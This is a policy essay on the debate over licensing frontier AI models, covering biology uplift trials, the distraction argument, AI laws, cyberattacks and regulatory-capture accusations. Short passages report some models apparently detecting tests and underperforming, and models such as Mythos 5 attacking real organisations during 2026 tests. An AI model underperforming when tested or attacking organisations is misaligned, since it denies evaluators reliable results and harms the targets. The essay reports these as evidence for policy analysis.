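The objection held up better in the laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet with or without chatbots. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices attempted tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus, with no human guidance beyond safety training. The chatbot companies' safety classifiers were off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

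People who had chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. But the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

With only nine completions, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But it supports the Stanford group's belief that access to information was not the main obstacle, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, people with more than eight weeks, or the models of December 2026. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so people may get more help as they learn to use the models well.

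*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the evidence across several generations of models and finds the same split. Uplift is large for information and substantial for design, but low and uncertain for carrying out the whole process. Uplift also hasn't risen steadily with newer models, possibly because some of them detect that they are being tested and underperform. It may differ between biological and other weapons. Experts who assessed one model for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) found the most worrying uplift for radiological weapons and the least for biological ones.

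### Marginal compared with what?

In 2023 the natural baseline for marginal risk was a search engine, but by 2026 a developer could compare its model with another developer's. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam, the company's new model, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Kimi users scored 6.6 on average and the Beam users 0.4. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but acknowledged that the trial was small, that it had a large outlier and that its results were not statistically significant.

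That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A tiny trial can easily miss a real effect, and a comparison between two models can't show that both are harmless. The choice of baseline is a bigger problem for regulators. If developers only have to show that each new model is little more dangerous than the last one released, every model can pass while the total danger grows. A licensing agency could avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed, for example at what people could do in 2023 without a chatbot. But then it would refuse to license models that add nothing to what anyone can already download.

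Basing licences on measured uplift would address much of the mismatch objection, but measuring uplift is slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last laboratory session, and by then the companies had released newer models.

### The claim about attention

The distraction argument began with two open letters that were not about licensing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with the essay *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They wrote that worries like those in the letter had "diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks". One of their examples of existing harm was the news site CNET, which had used an automated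 tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41.

On 30 May 2023, leading researchers and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent". They reasoned that most signatories must think runaway AI is some way off, or they would be demanding that companies shut down their data centres. In that case, they argued, society should put existing harms first and build institutions that could also handle new risks later. They wrote that extreme risks should be part of the conversation but "should not dominate it".

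Their argument assumes that preparing for a distant danger can wait, but that depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger arrives. A government that needs five years to develop tests and hire experts should start at least five years ahead. Lazar and colleagues were probably right, though, that practice with existing harms would help, since an agency that had already investigated AI incidents would be better prepared for a serious one.

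After Altman's Senate hearing, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said that a licence could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies avoid liability, according to the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. She also said that talk of future harms allowed the industry to "position accountability right out into the future". In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while AI contributed to wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

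The academics who wrote most about licensing relied less on the argument that it would distract from existing harms. Kapoor and Narayanan's June essay on licensing doesn't make this argument. In the policy brief, Guha and colleagues warned only in passing that hurried proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire", and wrote mostly about how they might fail or backfire.

### A licence for both kinds of harm

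Some supporters of licensing rejected the choice between addressing existing harms and addressing future risks. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), an open letter sent to congressional leaders in October, called it a "false choice". The letter came from Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter that Kapoor and Narayanan criticised. Like Blumenthal and Hawley, the two groups wanted to license high-risk uses of narrower systems as well as general-purpose models, with the strictest checks on the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before deploying it.

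This answers the claim that licensing must neglect existing harms. It also answers Tom Wheeler's objection, published by Brookings a few months later, that licensing is "especially insufficient" if it covers only the most capable systems. Many existing harms come from hiring software, face recognition and image generators that would not meet a threshold for frontier models.

But a broader licence makes it even harder to choose the criteria. Guha and colleagues point out that goals such as fairness and privacy can conflict. An agency can't check whether a model treats racial groups equally without data on race, which privacy rules may discourage it from collecting. When the Biden administration told federal agencies to assess racial disparities in their own programmes, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. Researchers have also proved that some definitions of fairness can't all hold at once,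 so a law that required models to be "fair" would leave officials to choose among those definitions.

### Testing the distraction claim on voters

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about existing harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 people each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

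Three groups of participants each saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

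Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, they slightly increased the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

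Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the public responds more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than to talk of extinction. If so, legislators who follow public opinion have a strong reason to keep working on existing harms.

These experiments cannot show how legislators behave. A participant can rate every risk as serious, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. Staff, money and lobbying also matter, and Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint was largely about resources. Reading five headlines once also differs greatly from years of meetings with companies that prefer to discuss future models.

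### What legislatures did

A better test is what legislatures passed while they were also debating frontier safety. These are some of the main laws:

| Law | Enacted | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Both existing harms and systemic risks |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes |
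| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |
| California's SB 243 | October 2025 | Companion chatbots, especially their effects on children and suicidal users |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Severe harms from frontier models |
| EU amendment on "nudification" apps | July 2026 | AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material |

California is the most informative case because its debate over frontier safety was the most heated. In the 30 days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them about deepfakes. A year later, he signed SB 53 and the chatbot law within two weeks of each other. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request.

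Laws against discrimination did worse. Colorado's legislature postponed SB 24-205 before it took effect, and the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. In October California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted automated decisions about firing and discipline. Businesses objected to the cost, the EU lacked technical standards, and the Trump administration opposed disparate-impact liability itself, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for these setbacks.

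There is little sign that the debate over frontier models crowded out other AI laws, though nobody can know what legislators would have passed without it. Congress has also never seriously tried to write a licensing law, which would take far more of its time than a few hearings.

### Attacks that are already happening

The distraction argument depends on separating speculative harms from existing ones, and AI-enabled cyberattacks are now an existing harm. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (Nippon.com,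 *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports don't establish how many. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

Both sides of the 2023 debate can claim some credit. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules ready in advance, and cyberattack was among the capabilities that worried them. Kapoor and Narayanan listed security among the real harms that science-fiction worries were drawing attention away from, though they were thinking mostly of attackers tricking chatbots into leaking data or taking harmful actions. Lazar and colleagues predicted that a "rogue human" with AI's help would do damage well before a rogue AI did.

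The evidence gives less support to the view that AI acting against people's wishes is imaginary. During tests in the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 and models from other companies attacked real organisations. These attacks were far from an extinction event, but legislators who spent time on loss of control in 2023 were preparing for something that began to happen, on a small scale, within three years. AI-assisted biological attacks remain a forecast.

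A licence might still have done little about the attacks of autumn 2026. The British agency said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. The Stanford group's mismatch argument applies here too, with better evidence than the group had for biology. Licensing only the newest American models would miss most of these attackers, while requiring prompt software updates would stop many of them. The case for a licence is stronger for the next generation of attacks, because today's best closed models give some idea of what open ones will do within a year.

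### What the critics wanted instead

The critics' own proposals mostly called for companies to disclose information. On 26 June 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan published *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, an essay also available from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They asked how often chatbots gave wrong medical advice, defamed people or produced biased answers, and replied to each question, "We don't know." They wanted companies to report how they define and detect each kind of harm, how often users encounter it, and how well the safeguards work. Companies would not have to read every conversation, because they could estimate the frequencies from a small sample.

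They had also joined Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers in advising the US government. AI as Normal Technology's *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI* summarises their advice, which included tracking the data and models behind each product, as American car regulators track faulty brakes, and giving outside researchers access to closed models. Guha and colleagues wanted to model their incident reports on existing systems for drugs and aviation. To oversee auditors, they suggested a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Auditors do need oversight, since the board reviewed more than 800 audits in 2022 and expected to find deficiencies in 40% of them.

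Some of these ideas became law with the critics' help. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Cuéllar, one of the Stanford paper's authors, co-led the report. Bommasani was a lead writer, and Narayanan and Anderljung reviewed the draft. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and outside assessment. SB 53 drew on the report and requires developers of frontier models to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

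SB 53 mainly addresses the dangers that critics thought were getting too much attention. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't require companies to report how often their chatbots give bad medical advice. This focus on catastrophic risks is probably the best evidence for a mild form of the distraction claim. California's companion chatbot law comes closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan wanted, because from July 2027 operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

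The record on publishing information is also mixed. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the EU has a similar rule. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) warns that such rules often fail to require the information that would serve their goals, that governments may not enforce them, and that disclosure may not change what developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers, who included Kapoor and Bommasani, added new questions.

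Outside audits have made the least progress in law. SB 53 requires large developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The EU's voluntary code of practice generally expects outside evaluation of the most capable models. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the AI debate supported all three.

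Companies can produce the kind of statistics the critics asked for. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Few companies publish such figures regularly. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, reviewed what 13 organisations had disclosed about the effects of their models. It reported in 2026 that the public knew more than ever about how people use AI, but still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were.

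## Market concentration, regulatory capture and accusations of bad faith

Critics of licensing also asked who would gain from it. They used the phrase "regulatory capture" for several different claims:

- Licensing would favour large companies. This predicts an effect, and the evidence would be fewer competitors or higher prices.
- The regulator would come to serve the companies it licenses. This describes a process, and the evidence would be in the regulator's decisions.
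- Companies asked for licences because they wanted to shut out competitors. This is an accusation about motive, which is hard to prove without internal documents or candid witnesses.

### What the academics claimed

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan mostly predicted the effects of licensing. They thought a few large companies already stood to profit most from generative AI, by adding it to their apps, selling access to models or selling chips. They expected five risks to get worse if only a handful of companies could legally build the best models. These were shared security flaws, identical hiring decisions, a few developers deciding what counts as acceptable speech, chatbots shifting public opinion on a huge scale, and regulatory capture.

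The first four risks can arise without a licence. The essay itself points out that thousands of apps already ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released without needing permission. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing have also increased their share without licensing. So the question is how much concentration a licence would add.

Their passage on capture comes close to accusing AI companies of bad motives. They write that the lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", although lobbying is only an attempt to influence the government. But their prediction is about the effects of lobbying. If it succeeded, AI companies would have more power in policy debates and could then dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders instead of answering them. That is a reasonable worry in a field where companies hold most of the evidence about their own models.

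Guha and colleagues also predict that licensing would favour established companies, and warn that licensing regimes are "particularly susceptible to capture". They barely discuss motive, though they remark in their policy brief that companies may fear competition. They expect demanding registration rules to concentrate the industry too, but think licensing would probably do more damage.

### Evidence from drugs and licensed professions

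The Stanford group had no frontier AI licences to study, so it relied on evidence from other industries. It cited one study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to market at $1.141 billion, and another that found makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

The drug figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The study covered only 63 of the 355 products that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018, and it estimated the whole cost of research and development. Companies would pay much of that cost without a regulator, and the effect on competition depends on the cost that the licence adds.

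If an AI licence required a fixed $5 million in testing and legal work, it would add 71% to the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP model, which is about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. It would add 7% to the $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP model, and 0.5% to a billion-dollar training run. The $5 million is illustrative, but any fixed cost falls hardest on the smallest developers the law covers. Waiting for approval could hurt them more than the expense, because a large company can keep selling its existing models during a review and a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

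The evidence on licensed professions is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite a 2015 White House report, which found that licensing reduces employment in the licensed occupations and that unlicensed workers earn less than licensed workers with similar education and experience. By one historical account, licensing rules combined with racist admissions policies at unions and professional schools sharply reduced the share of African Americans in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing. That history is mainly relevant to proposals by some organisations to license individual AI practitioners.

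On the other side, the Stanford group cites studies which found that licensing previously unregulated health professions improved the quality of care, including one on early midwifery laws and deaths in childbirth. Other studies suggest that quality improves less and less as requirements get stricter. A basic licence in an unregulated field may therefore be worthwhile even if later additions are not, which supports licensing AI. But examiners had a fair idea of what a competent midwife does, while AI regulators still lack an agreed test of a safe model.

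The comparison with licensed professions may also exaggerate the harm to competition. A licence can be the main barrier to becoming a plumber, because a plumber needs little money to start work, but a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips even if no licence is required.

As evidence of capture, Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health-care occupations. This is evidence about how licensing laws get passed, not about whom the licensing boards went on to serve. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the agency that issued radio licences, complained that the licences came to protect the businesses holding them, which is closer to what critics mean by capture.

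China's filing system is a more direct comparison because it covers chatbots. The regulator has accepted hundreds of services, and young companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with Alibaba and Baidu. A government can evidently require approval before release without leaving only a handful of companies in the market. But a set of test questions costs far less than a drug trial, and China's rules do not require a licence to train a model. An American licence that took months of safety testing could do more harm to competition.

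### Can licensing be both unenforceable and bad for competition?

One critic of Kapoor and Narayanan objected in 2023 that licensing could hardly be both unenforceable and a barrier to competition. If the government cannot stop unlicensed developers, licensed companies gain little protection from competition. The critic allowed one exception, where the law harms unlicensed developers but not enough to prevent the danger.

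This exception covers more cases than it might seem to, because a single developer can defeat a nonproliferation policy by publishing a model's weights, while competition depends on how many sellers customers can choose from. Suppose 20 developers could build a model with some dangerous ability. After a licensing law passes, five large companies get licences, 14 smaller ones comply by giving up, and one ignores the law and publishes its weights. Anyone can now get the ability, and the number of legal sellers has fallen from 20 to five.

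Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore answer that a licence would bind law-abiding small developers and miss the rest. This answer is weak against a frontier licence, because most small developers would never reach the compute threshold and so would not need one. The developers at risk are those that could afford to cross the threshold but not to get the licence, and there may not be many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics and non-profit groups to build state-of-the-art models, but most of them now can't afford the computing anyway. Their answer is much stronger against a low threshold, or a broad licence that also covers hiring software and other narrow systems.

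The outcome also depends on whether the law lets people use unlicensed models. If it does, those models compete with the licensed ones and hold down their prices, as Chinese open-weight models do today. Each unlicensed model that makes the law less effective then also makes the market less concentrated. If the law forbids their use, hospitals and banks will choose among the five legal sellers while criminals download an unlicensed model for free. Licensing would then be ineffective and also concentrate the market, the two faults that Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

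The American controls of 2026 partly test this argument. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies but does not stop foreign and open models from catching up. It also warns that other countries may turn to Chinese AI now that they have seen Washington cut off access to an American model.

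Among developers, though, the controls first hurt a leader. Anthropic lost its two best products for 18 days, which can only have helped its competitors. Some customers benefited more clearly. The organisations that Commerce allowed to use Mythos 5 early, and the 20 or so companies in OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, had better tools than their competitors for a few days or weeks. The controls mostly affected access to the best models, while Kapoor and Narayanan had worried about who could build them.

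The June letter did not look like capture either. The Stimson Center points out that the letter followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude, and that officials could use safety rules to discipline a company they dislike. The government would then be controlling the company for its own purposes, which is nearly the reverse of capture.

The conditions for capture existed by August, when officials explained their testing framework to a select group of large companies. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had also begun to draft a standard for rating jailbreaks. One innocent explanation is that these companies employ many of the people who understand the problem. A rule that favoured them without making anyone safer would be evidence of capture, but outsiders cannot look for one while the framework is secret.

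### The accusations of 2023

Some opponents were much blunter about motive than the academics. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, published an essay in June 2023 with a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The title refers to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they believed that alcohol was ruining the country, and bootleggers supported because they would get rich selling illegal liquor (Fortune, 2023).

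Andreessen (2023) calls the people who sincerely fear AI Baptists and those who would profit from regulating it bootleggers. In the passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he describes the bootleggers as "cynical operators" who usually win, and says the result is regulatory capture and a cartel.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is more careful than a plain accusation of bad faith, because it treats many supporters of regulation as sincere. Its weakness is that its main test for a bootlegger is whether someone would profit from a policy, and a person can profit from a policy and still believe in it.

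Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper in October that licensing AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he said some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

Ng repeated the charge to a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. He wrote that large companies wanted rules such as licensing to "pull up the ladder" behind them. He also accused non-profit groups of inventing dangers to raise money, and individuals of seeking attention and speaking fees. But he granted that some people who promote such fears are sincere. He proposed instead to regulate applications according to their risk and how many people they reach, partly because companies with many users can afford to comply. That would protect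 start-ups, but it would not catch a dangerous model before its release.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to keep AI in the hands of a few companies. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that LeCun expected the rules they preferred to result in open-source AI being "regulated out of existence".

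Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said that society had to deal with present harms, misuse by bad actors and the longer-term problem of controlling AI, and should not wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". According to Fortune (2023), Altman had told the senators in May that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to "comply with things". His proposal to license only projects above a certain scale was consistent with that.

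The article also quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that publishing very powerful AI would be a bad idea because people could do great harm with it. But he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He was explaining why OpenAI kept its models closed, not discussing licences. Still, his remarks show that the company's leaders had both reasons in mind at the time, so their motives may not have been simply sincere or cynical.

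Most of the accusations had less evidence behind them than this. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* argues that established companies often welcome regulation because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply. It concludes that Altman's testimony was a request for protection from open-source start-ups, something he "would never admit". The general observation is sound, but the claim about Altman is difficult to disprove because it treats the lack of an admission as expected.

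The accusers also had commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, Ng runs a fund that creates AI companies, and LeCun worked for the largest American publisher of open-weight models. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of every kind, accused Amodei that year of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source". Amodei dismissed the argument about openness as a "red herring", on the grounds that nobody can read a language model's workings as they can read ordinary source code. Almost everyone in the industry has a commercial interest in the debate, so such an interest is not enough to discredit an argument.

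### Why motives do not settle whether licensing works

Whether Altman proposed licensing sincerely or purely to keep out competitors, the chips in a large training run would be just as easy to find, and officials would still lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk.

The youth movement Encode Justice had no AI product to protect in 2023, but the broad licence it wanted would be harder to administer than anything Microsoft proposed.

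A warning can likewise serve a company's interests and still be correct. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used AI to carry out a large cyberattack with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun responded that such companies were using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). A year later, British and American authorities were reporting widespread attacks by people with AI agents. The danger was therefore real, although these later attacks do not prove every detail of Anthropic's report or reveal why the company published it.

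A company's motives matter when it is the only source of evidence. If a developer tells Congress that its unreleased model is dangerous, and nobody else has tested the model, legislators have to consider what the developer stands to gain. They should also read a company's draft law closely, because a small change in a threshold could exempt the company or burden a competitor. In both cases legislators need independent evidence, which is more useful than a guess about what an executive believes.

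### What companies asked for later

By March 2025, leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). When Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU into a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and the EU does not approve general-purpose models before release, but Altman did not defend the licence he had proposed two years earlier.

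In June 2026, Sam Altman asked Congress not to require federal approval before a model's release. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (2026) cites people familiar with his message as saying that he wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

By contrast, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article appeared on 10 June, two days before the government restricted Anthropic's models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, while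 the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything.

Anthropic (2026) set out several options in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Developers would test their own models, hire an independent evaluator and publish the results. An agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. To limit abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk. This is not quite a licence, because a developer that followed the rules would not have to wait for approval.

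The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It would therefore burden Anthropic and its largest competitors, which makes it a poor tool for shutting out start-ups. It could still put large open-weight developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic could obey an order to restrict access to a model because the model runs on its own servers, but a company that has published its model's weights could not.

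OpenAI changed its position again in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules covering a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, and said the rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents". CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company supported compulsory outside reviews.

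| Date | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | A licence or registration above some level of capability |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | A heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| Early June 2026 | OpenAI | More government testing, but no required approval |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with government power to block or reverse a release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory safety rules and independent assessment for a few large laboratories |

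### What a change of position can show

Altman's reversal has several possible explanations, though people often take it as proof that he was insincere in 2023. He may have wanted protection from competitors and later found a better way to get it. He may have believed in licensing and changed his mind as competition with China grew. He may also have told each audience what it wanted to hear, since Durbin and Graham were open to a new agency in 2023 and Cruz was hostile to one in 2025.

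A reversal is evidence of bad faith only to the extent that a cynical company was more likely to reverse than a sincere one. Suppose someone initially thinks a company is equally likely to be cynical or sincere, and gives a cynical company an 80% chance of dropping its support for licensing by 2025 and a sincere one a 50% chance. Learning of the reversal should raise their estimate that the company was cynical from 50% to about 62%. A much wider gap between the two chances is hard to justify, given how much the politics had changed.

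The simplest capture argument, that OpenAI wanted licensing mainly as a shield against cheap and open competitors, is also hard to reconcile with its later position. That motive would have given it more reason to support licensing in May 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1, than in 2023, yet it opposed prior approval. It may have concluded that an American licence would not stop a Chinese company, which would mean it had come to accept part of the academics' case.

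Lehane writes that OpenAI now supports some California bills it had not previously endorsed because of "the recent jump in capabilities". That may well be true, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later the same month. But the government's actions had also made a predictable law more attractive. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes executives at frontier companies who now wanted formal rules and told Politico that the improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

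Anthropic's conduct is slightly better evidence of sincerity. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases on the night the government forced it by letter to withdraw its two best models. But the fair and transparent process it asked for would also have protected it from another such letter.

The record shows that companies' positions on licensing are unstable. Legislators who wrote a licensing law because OpenAI supported licensing in May 2023 would have lost that support within two years, and an agency that relied on the companies' goodwill would have had the same problem. Altman's and Amodei's private reasons in 2023 remain unknown. Later speeches are unlikely to reveal them, though emails and board papers from that spring might.
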